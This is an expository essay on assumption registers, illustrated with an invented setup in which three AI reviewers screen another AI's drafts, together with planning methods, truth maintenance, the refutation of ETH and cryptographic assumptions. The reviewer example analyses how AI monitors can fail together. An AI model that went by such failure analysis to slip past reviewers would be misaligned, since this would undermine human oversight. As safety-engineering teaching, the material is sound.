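# Assumption registers: recording which safety claims depend on which premises

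## What an assumption register records

An assumption register is a maintained list of the statements that a safety or security argument takes for granted. Each entry links one statement to the conclusions that depend on it, and records an owner, the evidence for the statement and a sign that would show it had become false. When a statement fails, people who rely on the argument can look up which conclusions they have to withdraw. Cryptographers, safety engineers and military planners keep roughly similar records, under different names and with different degrees of care.

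An invented deployment shows why keeping an assumption register is worth the effort. Three AI reviewers check each text that another AI system drafts, and a text goes out if at least two of them approve it. Before launch, the team tested each reviewer on faulty texts, and each wrongly approved at most 5% of them. The team now reports that at most 0.725% of faulty texts go out.

A faulty text passes review only if at least two of the three reviewers miss the fault. If each misses it with probability 0.05, and the misses are independent, the probability of exactly two misses is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125, and the probability of three is 0.05³ = 0.000125. Adding these gives the figure of 0.00725.

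The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has proved what goes into it. Written out, the team's assumptions are these:

- **A1:** every text goes through review before release.
- **A2:** each tested reviewer misses at most 5% of faulty texts.
- **A3:** the reviewers miss faults independently of one another.
- **A4:** the versions in service are the versions that the team tested.
- **A5:** a person rereads every text before release and misses at most 5% of the faulty ones.

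The headline figure uses the first four assumptions. A test supports A2, but the only reason for assuming A3 is that it permits the multiplication. If A3 is wrong and all three reviewers miss exactly the same texts, 5% of faulty texts get out, about seven times the reported figure.

Without A3 the team can still make a weaker claim. If three reviewers each miss at most 50 of 1,000 faulty texts, they make at most 150 misses in total. A faulty text gets out only if at least two reviewers miss it, so at most 75 get out. The team therefore has two claims, C1, that at most 0.725% of faulty texts get out, which depends on A3, and C2, that at most 7.5% do, which does not. A5 separately supports C2, because a person who stops all but 5% of the faulty texts keeps the total under 7.5% whatever the reviewers do.

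### Claims, premises and assumptions

A claim is a statement about a system that an argument is meant to establish. A premise is any statement the argument uses to establish the claim, and an assumption is a premise that the argument does not itself establish. Evidence for an assumption may well exist elsewhere. A2, for example, has a test report, but the calculation takes the 5% as given and would give the same result if the report were wrong.

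ISO/IEC/IEEE's international standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of an unambiguously defined property, for some duration and under stated conditions. Most headline figures omit some of this. C1 has a property (the share of faulty texts that get out) and a limit (0.725%), but no duration or conditions. The entries in a register supply much of the missing information.

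An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. It is called a safety case when that property is safety. ISO/IEC/IEEE require the argument to be sound, which means that it is valid (if the premises are true, the conclusion must be) and that its premises are true. A colleague can check validity by reading the document, but soundness also depends on facts outside it, so an argument can become unsound when a supplier swaps one model for another, even if nobody changes the text.

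An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would leave at least one claim without support. A1, A2, A3 and A4 are all load-bearing because C1 needs every one of them. A5 is not currently load-bearing, because C2 would still have the reviewers as support if the person stopped rereading. A5 would become load-bearing if A4 failed.

Assumptions tend to share a spreadsheet with requirements, risks and limitations, and mixing them up causes trouble. A requirement is something that somebody must make true and test, such as "the release system must hold back any text with fewer than two approvals". A risk is something that may happen, such as the supplier updating a reviewer without notice. That update would make A4 false, so the risk belongs in A4's entry as a reason for doubt. A limitation is something that no claim covers. For example, neither C1 nor C2 covers how many sound texts the reviewers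 wrongly block, so both could hold even if that number were very high.

The same statement can be a requirement for some people and an assumption for others. A1, for example, is a requirement for the engineers who build the release path, but the analyst who computes 0.725% assumes it. It is easy to lose track of A1 at the handover, because each side may suppose that the other has checked it.

### The fields of an entry

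An entry first records the assumption's wording, which has to be precise enough that some observation could contradict it. "The reviewers are reliable" is too vague for that. A4, as listed above, is more precise but still loose, since a "version" might or might not include the instructions that the team gives the model. Numbers help where they make sense. The draft *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a template for UK government analysts, has one field for an assumption's numerical value and another for the range around it.

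The entry then lists the claims that depend on the assumption, with any proviso, and the component that the assumption concerns. The component field is useful even before anything goes wrong, because an engineer who is about to replace a reviewer can search for every assumption that mentions it. The evidence field should include what the evidence does not cover. The owner is a named person who is responsible for the entry, and the indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that signals possible failure.

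The expiry date is the field people are most tempted to leave blank, but evidence ages even when nothing visible has happened. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guidance on analytical quality, suggests a "sunset date" for data, after which they should be refreshed or reviewed, and another for a whole analysis or model, after which nobody should use it. The last field records what to do if the assumption fails. The team should decide this in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running.

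A4 is a good example because it is the assumption that ordinary maintenance breaks. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the companion standard on the structure of assurance cases, requires upkeep because changes in a system's design, surroundings or use can affect the assumptions behind the argument. The invented team's entry might read as follows.

| Field | Entry for A4 |
|---|---|
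| Wording | The three reviewers that judge live texts have the same model version, instructions and settings as the three in the test of 2 March. |
| Dependent claims | C1. Also C2, unless A5 holds. |
| Component | The three reviewers, two of which an outside supplier hosts. |
| Evidence | The configuration record from the test and the supplier's version labels. A change behind an unchanged label would not show up. |
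| Owner | The engineer in charge of the reviewer service, by name. |
| Indicator | Every verdict carries a version label and a fingerprint of the instructions and settings. The threshold is one mismatch with the test record. |
| Expiry | 31 May, 90 days after the test. |
| Action on failure | Withdraw C1 at once. Release texts only while the person in A5 rereads every one. Retest the changed reviewer before restoring C1. |

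The completed table shows a weakness that the one-line version of A4 did not. The evidence and the indicator both rely on the supplier's label, so neither would detect an unannounced change. The team could reduce this weakness by having the reviewers rejudge a fixed set of test texts every week.

### Assumption-Based Planning

The habit of asking what else would fail if an assumption proved wrong owes much to military planning. Around 1990 the US Army was working on doctrine for up to 30 years ahead, in an exercise called Army 21. Its planners had been extrapolating trends towards a likely future, which made little sense once the Cold War ended. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out the alternative they had developed at RAND, an American policy research institute. Planners start with an existing plan and identify what it takes for granted.

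They define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. They deliberately left truth out of the definition. They point out that "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is a judgement from indirect measurement, even though it looks like a fact. The 5% in A2 is similar.

An assumption is important in this sense if the plan would change significantly were the assumption false. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent heavily to prepare for it, but the plan would still work if the Army fought alone on some occasion. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was important, because the plan would be in serious trouble if they didn't.

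Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions under the Army's draft concept. The documents stated 15 of them openly; the other eight were implicit, and the team had to infer them. In the sample they printed, they judged only the implicit assumptions to be arguably important. This is a single case, and the same team both identified the assumptions and judged their importance. But it suggests that a register copied from a document's assumptions section may miss important assumptions.

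The second step is to look for vulnerable assumptions, those that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period. For Army 21, the team asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before describing the Army's role in it. Their questions showed what they thought might change. One question, whether the United States was still the world's policeman, directly concerned the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in global stability.

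The term "load-bearing" came later. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book of 2002 with the same title, uses it for what the earlier reports had called important assumptions. The book illustrates the method with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio, and for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable it prescribes three products:

- **Signposts** are events or thresholds that show an assumption to be broken or dangerously weak. A forecast of rain is one. For A4, a mismatched version label would do.
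- **Shaping actions** try to keep the assumption true. The diner phones ahead for a table; the team gets the supplier to agree in writing to freeze the reviewer versions.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for its failure. The diner with an unreliable car asks in advance to borrow a neighbour's, and the team keeps a fourth reviewer, already tested, in reserve.

Good signposts are harder to find than these examples suggest. Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and they concede that a single United Nations peacekeeping mission would not show that the UN had taken over from the United States. They also note that the planners may be the wrong people to watch for signposts. For example, signposts about foreign weapons technology matter to doctrine writers, but intelligence staff are often better placed to monitor them.

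Nobody can take every precaution at once, so the 1993 report includes a rule for timing. An action can wait if a warning will come early enough to carry it out, or if people can complete it quickly after a failure that comes without warning. Otherwise they should consider it now. For example, if the supplier can change a reviewer overnight and testing a replacement takes a week, people should test the fourth reviewer before anything goes wrong.

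There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing done in the short term can prove the worth of a planning method, and relied instead on whether planners find it useful. In one of Dewar's cases, from late 2000, the team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to think through a downturn, and the market fell before the company had got very far. This is a single case reported by the method's own developer, and the company was only partly ready. The argument for writing assumptions down therefore has to rest mainly on logic, since people cannot watch a premise they do not know they are using. An easy way to find more of these premises, Dewar suggests, is to show the list to an outsider with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions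 we could think of". The outsider will often want to add to it.

### What a flat log leaves out

Writing assumptions down is already routine outside safety work. The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book defines an assumptions log as a register of assumptions that have been risk-assessed and signed off. Each entry should describe the assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The book uses "should" to mean "comply or explain". According to *Energy security and net zero modelling*, the UK's energy department, DESNZ, expects a log with every new model it buys. Its reviewers also have to check for implicit assumptions, such as that people make rational economic decisions.

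These logs contain most of the fields in the specimen above, and sometimes more. The *Assumptions and decision log guide* has 17 fields, including one for the other assumptions on which an entry depends, but none for the conclusion that would fail if the assumption were false. The closest are the fields for where the analysis applies the assumption and which project documents deal with it. These help a reader find which document to revise, but not which sentence in it to remove.

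A flat log has a rating instead of that link. The *Assumptions and caveats log* of a GOV.UK data project, last updated in 2021, grades each assumption red, amber or green for quality and again for its impact on "the outputs" as a whole. This may be enough for a model that produces one number, such as a forecast of energy demand. But a safety argument usually supports several claims of different strength, and a single rating leaves out the important information, which is how each claim depends on the assumption. A1 and A3 would both be rated red for impact, and the team loses C1 if either fails. But C2 survives if A3 fails, whereas if A1 fails, C2 depends on one person rereading every text.

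## Working out which claims fall when an assumption fails

For each claim, the team lists its support sets, which are the groups of assumptions that are enough to establish the claim but would not be if any one assumption were removed. The claim is still supported as long as all the assumptions in at least one of its support sets hold. This list can show that C2 is still supported when A3 fails, which an impact rating can't.

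*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a truth maintenance system (TMS) that computes these lists for programs that reason from guesses. The method grew partly out of work on faulty electronic circuits. One earlier program assumed that every component in a circuit worked, predicted what a technician would measure, and compared the prediction with the measurement. A wrong prediction meant that at least one of the assumptions behind it was false. To locate the fault, the program needed a record of which assumptions each prediction used, and it had to keep reasoning even when some assumptions contradicted one another. Existing truth maintenance systems handled only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, and switching to another was slow.

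### How the system builds a label

De Kleer's system has two parts, a problem solver and a truth maintenance system. The problem solver contains the knowledge of the subject and draws the inferences. For each inference, it tells the truth maintenance system which statements led to which conclusion. The truth maintenance system stores these steps and works out what follows from what. It treats every statement as a symbol without meaning, so it cannot detect a bad inference.

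Each statement has a label that lists its support sets. An assumption starts with one support set containing only itself. For a conclusion, the system merges one support set from each premise, and does this for every combination. If several inference steps lead to the same conclusion, it pools the resulting support sets.

In de Kleer's worked example, the letters A to E are assumptions. The statement x + y = 1 has the support sets {A, B} and {B, C, D}, and x = 1 has {A, C} and {D, E}. Together the two statements imply y = 0. Combining one support set from each statement gives four candidate support sets for y = 0: {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, D, E} and {B, C, D, E}.

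The system then deletes two of these sets. It removes {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is already enough, and keeping the larger set would suggest that the conclusion depends on D when it doesn't. It removes {A, B, D, E} because it has already found that A, B and E contradict one another. Contradictory assumptions imply every statement and its opposite, so they give no reason to believe y = 0. The final label is {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

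De Kleer requires every label to be sound, consistent, complete and minimal. In a register, an unsound label lists a set of assumptions that isn't sufficient for the claim, so people will keep the claim when it has no support. An incomplete label omits a sufficient set, so they will withdraw a claim that they could have kept. Completeness covers only the recorded inference steps, since no system can list an argument that nobody has given it.

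An inference step can also turn out to be wrong. De Kleer therefore attaches an extra assumption, in effect "this step is sound", to any step that people may want to take back. Rejecting that assumption removes everything that depended on the step.

Labels can grow quickly. If a claim has ten requirements, and either of two assumptions can meet each one, those 20 assumptions give the claim 2¹⁰ = 1,024 support sets. An eleventh requirement of the same kind would double that number. In general, n assumptions form 2ⁿ possible sets. De Kleer nevertheless considers the system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only the smallest sets and because a contradiction within a small set rules out every larger set that contains it. A spreadsheet should easily handle a safety register with a few dozen entries and one or two arguments per claim.

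### Labels for the three reviewers

The invented team's argument needs one intermediate statement, R: each reviewer in service misses at most 5% of faulty texts. The inference steps are as follows.

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A2, A4 | R | The versions in service are the ones that the team tested |
| A1, A3, R | C1 | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725 |
| A1, R | C2 | 3 × 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.075 |
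| A5 | C2 | 5% is less than 7.5% |
| C1 | C2 | 0.725% is less than 7.5% |

The calculation for C1 uses a miss rate of exactly 5%, while A2 gives only an upper limit. This does not weaken C1, because a lower miss rate can only lower the result. If each reviewer misses a faulty text with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of two or three misses is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which increases as p goes from 0 to 1.

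C2 follows from the earlier count, without multiplication. Every faulty text that gets out involves at least two misses, which gives 7.5% whether or not the reviewers tend to err together.

The team cannot improve on that figure without another assumption. If each of the three possible pairs of reviewers misses a different 2.5% of the faulty texts, then each reviewer misses exactly 5%, and 7.5% of the faulty texts get through. Three identical reviewers would let through only 5%.

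R has the single support set {A2, A4}, and C1 has {A1, A2, A3, A4}. C2 starts with three support sets: {A1, A2, A4}, {A5}, and the one it inherits from C1. The system deletes the inherited set because it includes every assumption in {A1, A2, A4}. To see the effect of a failed assumption, the team crosses out every support set that contains it.

| Situation | Support for C1 | Support for C2 |
|---|---|---|
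| All five assumptions hold | {A1, A2, A3, A4} | {A1, A2, A4} and {A5} |
| A3 fails | None | {A1, A2, A4} and {A5} |
| A4 then fails as well | None | {A5} |

After the second failure, C2 depends entirely on the person who rereads the texts. The labels haven't changed, so if the team goes back to the tested versions, it can restore {A1, A2, A4} without working anything out again. The labels also show that no single failure can leave C2 without support, but the failure of A5 together with any one of A1, A2 and A4 can.

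A claim that loses its support may still be true. De Kleer similarly distinguishes not believing a statement from believing its negation. If the reviewers all missed exactly the same 0.5% of the faulty texts, C1 would still be true, but the team would have no grounds for reporting it.

Evidence against a claim is also evidence against the assumptions behind it. Suppose an audit, large enough to rule out chance, finds that 3% of faulty texts got out. C1 is then false, so A1, A2, A3 and A4 cannot all be true. The team records the combination as contradictory, and C1 loses its only support set. C2 keeps both of its sets, because neither contains all four assumptions. The audit doesn't show which assumption is false. But if the logs show that every text went through review in the tested versions, and a repeat test finds the same miss rates, A3 becomes the most likely to be false. The circuit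 program narrowed down a fault in the same way.

### How likely a claim is to fail

De Kleer's labels treat an assumption as either in use or not, but the team may want to know how likely a claim is to be false when its assumptions are uncertain. If the inference steps are sound, a claim can be false only if at least one assumption in its support set is false. The probability that the claim is false is therefore at most the sum of those assumptions' probabilities of being false, whether or not the assumptions fail independently.

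Suppose the team puts the probability of being false at 1% for A1, 3% for A2, 20% for A3, 2% for A4 and 10% for A5. C1 depends on A1 to A4, so the probability that it is false is at most the sum of theirs, 26%. Most of that comes from A3, so testing A3 further would help most. The limit isn't very pessimistic here, because the probability that at least one of the four is false can't be lower than the 20% for A3 alone. It becomes less useful with long lists. A hundred assumptions with a 1% chance of failure each give a limit of 100%, which rules nothing out, although the chance that at least one had failed would be 63% if the failures were independent.

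For C2, the sum is 6% through {A1, A2, A4} and 10% through {A5}. C2 can be false only if both support sets contain a false assumption, so its chance of being false is at most the smaller figure, 6%. Multiplying the two figures to get 0.6% would require the sets to fail independently, and having no assumption in common doesn't guarantee this. For example, a sudden rush of work might lead an engineer to let some texts skip review on the same day that the person starts skimming.

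Multiplying the failure probabilities of two arguments gives the wrong answer when the arguments share an assumption. Suppose an outside laboratory also tests the three reviewers and also finds that each misses at most 5% of faulty texts. The team now has two arguments about the reviewers in service, but both depend on A4, because neither test is relevant if the supplier has since changed the models. Suppose also that A4 has a 10% chance of being false and each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, all independently. Each argument then has a 10.9% chance of failing, and multiplying gives a 1.2% chance that both fail. The actual chance is just over 10%, because both fail whenever A4 is false. The second test protects against a mistake in the first but does almost nothing about the larger risk that the models have changed.

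### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, theorists who study how long computation takes had to work out which results across a whole literature fall with an assumption. The assumption concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It held that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, held that no algorithm keeps a fixed proportional saving in the exponent as the conditions get longer.

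ETH and SETH are both false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose exponent grows roughly as n log log n / √(log n). For large enough n, that is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) soon gave a second refutation, with a proof formalized in the proof checker Lean.

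The evidence for ETH had always been thin. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Gasarch (2026) published notes from about two years earlier on why people believed it. The notes offered only Gasarch's opinion and the fact that many researchers had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one. An accurate evidence field in the register would have contained much the same.

Researchers had nevertheless proved many theorems of the form "if ETH holds, then problem X takes at least this long". The usual proof is a reduction, a way of turning any 3-SAT formula into an instance of X, so that a fast algorithm for X would also solve 3-SAT fast. The reductions and the conditional theorems are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to believe that X is slow. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of lower bounds that relied on ETH in the hundreds,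 if not thousands. These were easy to find because the hypothesis appears in the statement of each theorem.

Fortnow lists three well-known results that depended on ETH or SETH and turned out differently from one another. When a hypothesis fails, Fortnow points out, its consequences aren't necessarily false.

**Clique** is the problem of finding the largest group of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. ETH implied that solving it takes time exponential in the number of vertices. That claim is now false as well as unsupported. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set, the problem of finding the largest group with no two vertices joined, among those that gain a subexponential algorithm. Swapping the joined and unjoined pairs in a graph turns one problem into the other, so Clique has such an algorithm too.

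Exhaustive search finds a clique of fixed size k in about n^k steps, and under ETH any algorithm's exponent had to grow in proportion to k. Nobody has refuted this bound, but it needed a new support set. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Stefan Szeider proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis to supply one. It concerns graphs whose vertices form a grid of k rows and k columns, where the task is to pick one vertex from each row so that every two are joined. The hypothesis is that no algorithm does substantially better than trying all k^k choices. This used to be a theorem under ETH. Szeider made it an assumption in its own right because the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to break it and it implies the old result about cliques of size k.

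**Orthogonal Vectors** is the problem of deciding whether a set of n lists of zeros and ones contains two that never have a one in the same position. Under SETH, no algorithm could do much better than comparing every pair, which takes about n² steps. Other results depended on this one, including the evidence that computing the edit distance between two strings (the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other) takes roughly quadratic time. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors from a different hypothesis about satisfiability, which also restores the edit-distance result through the existing reductions. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) proves lower bounds without any hypothesis, but only for constant-depth circuits, a restricted model of computation.

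Most of the other bounds can be repaired much as C1 was replaced by C2, with a weaker claim from a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues go back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, or SH, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. SH rules out algorithms whose exponent is the input length L raised to a power below 1, such as L^0.99, and the new algorithms don't come close to that. The old reductions can then be reused. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of size about s^b, SH rules out exponents with a power below 1/b for the target problem. For example, the size is squared in a reduction to finding a round trip through every vertex of a graph drawn without crossing edges. ETH ruled out any exponent for this problem that grows more slowly than √n, and SH still rules out n^0.49. Since ETH implies SH, these weaker bounds always had a less demanding support set. However,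 they are less precise, because SH cannot separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor.

OpenAI's algorithm doesn't make any real formula easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. ETH was a claim about what happens as n grows without limit, and only claims of that kind depended on it.

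Some of the replacement support is less independent than it looks. The Line Distortion problem is to determine how much one has to stretch the distances in a graph to lay its vertices out along a line. Szeider recovers its old ETH bound from the k × k Clique Hypothesis. Molter proves a nearly identical bound from FPT ≠ W[1], the long-standing assumption that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time F(k) × n^c with the same c for every k. The two arguments name different assumptions, but the k × k Clique Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], so if FPT ≠ W[1] is refuted, both arguments fail. A register that lists the two assumptions separately needs to record that implication.

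Even hypotheses with no known logical link can fail together. In October 2026, AI systems produced algorithms that broke ETH and two other hardness assumptions, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and the other about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another in November. A result with one proof from ETH and another from the three-numbers assumption would have had two separate support sets at the start of October and none at the end. Hybrid key exchange, which combines two methods so that either one is enough to keep a key secret, also faces the risk that both will fail together.

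## How cryptographic protocols state what each guarantee needs

Cryptographers can seldom prove outright that a protocol is secure, so they use a reduction, as the theorists did with ETH, to show that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that seems too hard to solve. The theorem includes most of its assumptions, so a register keeper can copy much of an entry from it.

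### The parts of a security theorem

A security theorem needs a security goal, which defines what counts as a break. For a protocol that sets up secret keys, a common goal is that an attacker can't tell a session's key from a random string. The theorem also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. The usual threat model for internet protocols gives the attacker control of the whole network, including the power to read, delete and insert messages. Finally, the theorem needs a hardness assumption, which is that a particular mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. A reduction then shows that an attacker who could break the protocol could also solve that problem.

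Suppose a program breaks one of q sessions with probability δ. A cryptographer can use it to try to solve the hard problem by picking one session at random, building an instance of the problem into that session's messages, and running the other sessions normally while the program attacks. The program can't distinguish the chosen session from the others, so it attacks that one with probability 1/q, and a successful attack there reveals the solution. The cryptographer therefore solves the problem with probability at least δ/q. If no feasible method solves it with probability above ε, then δ is at most q × ε.

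This argument also needs every session to have a different random label, since an attacker could otherwise pass off messages from one session as belonging to another. Suppose the labels have 128 bits. There are fewer than q²/2 pairs of sessions, and each pair has the same label with probability 1/2^128, so the chance of any repeat is below q²/2^129. Adding the two ways for the argument to fail gives

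δ ≤ q × ε + q²/2^129.

For about a billion sessions (q = 2^30) and ε = 2^-100, the first term is 2^-70 and the second is 2^60/2^129 = 2^-69. The total is 3 × 2^-70, or about one chance in 4 × 10^20. As with the bound on C1, the terms add whether or not the failures are independent.

The first term depends on the hardness of the problem. If a better algorithm raised ε to 2^-30, that term alone would reach 1 and the theorem would no longer limit anything. The second term depends on the random number generator. A faulty generator with only 2^40 possible labels would change this term to q²/2^41, far above 1.

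The bound also depends on the number of sessions. At 2^50 sessions the total rises to about 2^-29, or one in 500 million. A register entry should therefore state the largest number of sessions the claim covers, and a count of sessions would serve as the indicator.

The factor q in the first term comes from having to guess which session the program will attack. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses little or nothing in this way. To make up for a loose reduction, designers have to choose larger parameters, which can make the scheme inefficient. *Tight Reductions for SIS-with-Hints Assumptions with Applications to Anonymous Credentials* (Nguyen and Siemer, 2026) gives a tight reduction for a scheme that lets people prove facts about themselves without revealing who they are. The tight reduction avoids a fourfold increase in the size of each credential.

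### Idealised assumptions and stand-ins

Some cryptographic proofs use convenient assumptions that are known to be false. Many treat a hash function, which condenses any input into a short string, as a random oracle, a public black box that gives a fresh random answer to each new input and repeats its answer when an input is repeated. No real hash function works like this, because anyone can read its code. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Their examples are contrived, and cryptographers still rely on such proofs. But since the hash function is not a random oracle, a more useful register entry would be that no attack on this protocol exploits the difference between the two.

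A trusted setup is an assumption about what people did in the past. For example, a protocol may need the product of two large primes that nobody knows. Whoever multiplied the primes must have kept no copy of them, and if they did keep one, the protocol's later behaviour may not show it. So the evidence field can only describe who took part and how they destroyed the secret.

In 2003 Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could show them to be false. If an assumption is falsifiable, a challenger can publish a random puzzle whose solution would let anyone quickly check that the assumption has failed. The assumption that nobody can factor large numbers is falsifiable in this way. A knowledge assumption holds that anyone who can produce a certain kind of answer must have built it in a particular way. More formally, the assumption is that for every program that produces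 such answers, a second program, called an extractor, can use the first program's workings to recover how it built them. Knowledge assumptions aren't falsifiable in Naor's sense, because refuting one means showing that some program has no extractor, and solving a puzzle doesn't show this.

Canetti's framework of universal composability, published in 2001, lets cryptographers prove a protocol secure using an imaginary, ideal component and later replace that component with a real one. Suppose a messaging protocol needs a directory of public keys. The designers first prove the protocol secure assuming an incorruptible directory that always returns the right key for a name. Whoever designs the real directory must separately show that every attack on it has a matching attack on the imaginary one with the same visible effects, so that no surrounding program could distinguish the two. Canetti's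 composition theorem then allows the real directory to replace the imaginary one without a new proof of the messaging protocol.

Until somebody supplies that second proof, the directory is an assumption, and its register entry needs an owner. The second proof may rest on further assumptions. For example, two people can't even exchange a sealed digital bid to Canetti's standard without some setup they both trust.

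### What survives when one component fails

Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for encrypted group chats, has a gap of this kind by design. It relies on two services that each provider must build. A delivery service stores users' public keys and carries their messages, and an authentication service vouches that a key belongs to a named user. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025) describes what an attacker gains by taking over each service, or by stealing particular secrets from a client, usually one user's device. Some of these cases follow.

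| What the attacker has | What still holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery service | The attacker cannot read messages or insert ones that clients will accept | Delivery itself. The service can block messages, and it may learn who is in a group |
| The authentication service | Recovery from stolen keys and the secrecy of old messages, if clients verify keys in some other way | The attacker can join a group disguised as another device of one of its members |
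| The key to one message | The secrecy of every other message | The secrecy of that message |
| The secret from which one sender derives message keys | Earlier messages, if clients have deleted the old keys, and messages from other senders | That sender's messages until the group next changes its keys |
| A client's signature key | Authentication of the other members | The attacker can pose as that client until it gets new credentials and the group rejects the old ones |

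The row for the authentication service shows that one guarantee has two support sets. Members can know who is in their group if the authentication service is honest, or if they check one another's keys separately, for instance by scanning a code on each other's phones. A public log of every key issued to each user also helps, but it only lets people detect a false key after somebody has issued it, and the attacker may have read messages by then.

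The row for the delivery service has a proviso about the simplest type of credential, which doesn't cryptographically tie a user's name to the key. With this type, a malicious delivery service can more easily substitute its own key, unless users verify identities another way. A provider who chose it to save effort would make secrecy depend on the delivery service, possibly without noticing.

Beurdouche and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on devices from the threat model, and they note that MLS doesn't stop one member from replaying another's message within the same period between key changes. They assume that honest clients follow the specification, which they admit is hard to get right. Clients also have to delete old keys promptly, so a phone that has been offline for months endangers the whole group. They recommend evicting clients that stay idle too long.

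Their list of supporting proofs has the same problem as A4. The three analyses that cover large parts of the protocol examine drafts 7, 11 and 12, but providers use the final standard. Later papers examine individual components, and at least one addresses the final version. Anyone who cites the earlier proofs for a running service still has to check what changed between those drafts and the final standard.

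TLS 1.3 protects connections between web browsers and servers. Rescorla (2018), *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, is the original specification, which a revised edition has since replaced. In an appendix to the revision, Rescorla lists eight properties of the handshake that sets up the keys and five of the record layer that then encrypts the data, along with the conditions they depend on. Forward secrecy, for example, means that somebody who steals a long-term key can't use it to read past sessions. It holds only if both sides have erased the session keys, and it doesn't hold in a mode that relies solely on a key the two sides already share. The record layer's guarantees hold if the handshake produced strong secrets and nobody encrypts more data with one key than the specification allows.

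Rescorla's arrangement is easier to use for an engineer who wants to know what forward secrecy depends on, but an operator whose delivery service has just been hacked needs the arrangement that Beurdouche and colleagues chose. A register that stores the links between assumptions and claims can produce both.

The revision of TLS also turned two assumptions into requirements, which makes someone responsible for meeting them but doesn't guarantee that they hold. Forward secrecy depends on fresh keys for each connection, and the revision forbids clients and servers to reuse them. The earlier text recommended changing keys before they reached the limit on data per key, and the revision requires it.

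Rescorla also lists what TLS doesn't provide. An attacker who learns a traffic secret can compute all the later ones on that connection, and only a new handshake helps. An MLS group, by contrast, can recover after an attacker steals a member's secrets. TLS also depends on its random number generator for more than unique labels. If the generator is broken, an attacker may work out its internal state from the random values that TLS sends in the open, and then predict the secret keys. Rescorla suggests using separate generators for public and secret values, which is a hedging action in Dewar's sense.

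### The break of SIDH

Many protocols can depend on the same hardness assumption, and that assumption may fail with little warning. The US standards agency NIST has run a public competition since 2016 to find encryption methods that would withstand quantum computers. In July 2022 it picked its first winners and kept a method called SIKE as a candidate for a further round. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein recalls, in a message to the TLS mailing list, that NIST discussed one known line of attack in its report that month and concluded that "there has been no impact on SIKE". On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke SIKE.

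SIKE is built on a key exchange called SIDH. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022) compares SIDH to two people walking through a maze. The places in the maze are elliptic curves, a type of equation, and the passages are isogenies, which are maps between curves. Alice and Bob start at the same public curve, take secret walks, and publish the curves where they end up. Finding a path between two given curves seems to be very hard. But if each repeats their own walk from the other's curve, they don't arrive at the same place. So that they do, each also publishes where their walk sends certain points of the starting curve. Researchers had long worried that these extra points revealed too much.

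Castryck and Decru showed that the extra points let an attacker work out Bob's walk one step at a time. Each step has three possible directions, and the attacker can use the points to test a guess, so two tests per step are always enough. A walk of 100 steps therefore needs at most 200 tests, whereas guessing the whole walk at once would mean searching 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possibilities. Longer keys don't help much, because the attack's running time grows too slowly with key length. Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest of SIKE's proposed parameter sets in about an hour. Pope and several collaborators rewrote it in free software, and their version broke the same set in ten minutes on a laptop and the largest set in one to two hours.

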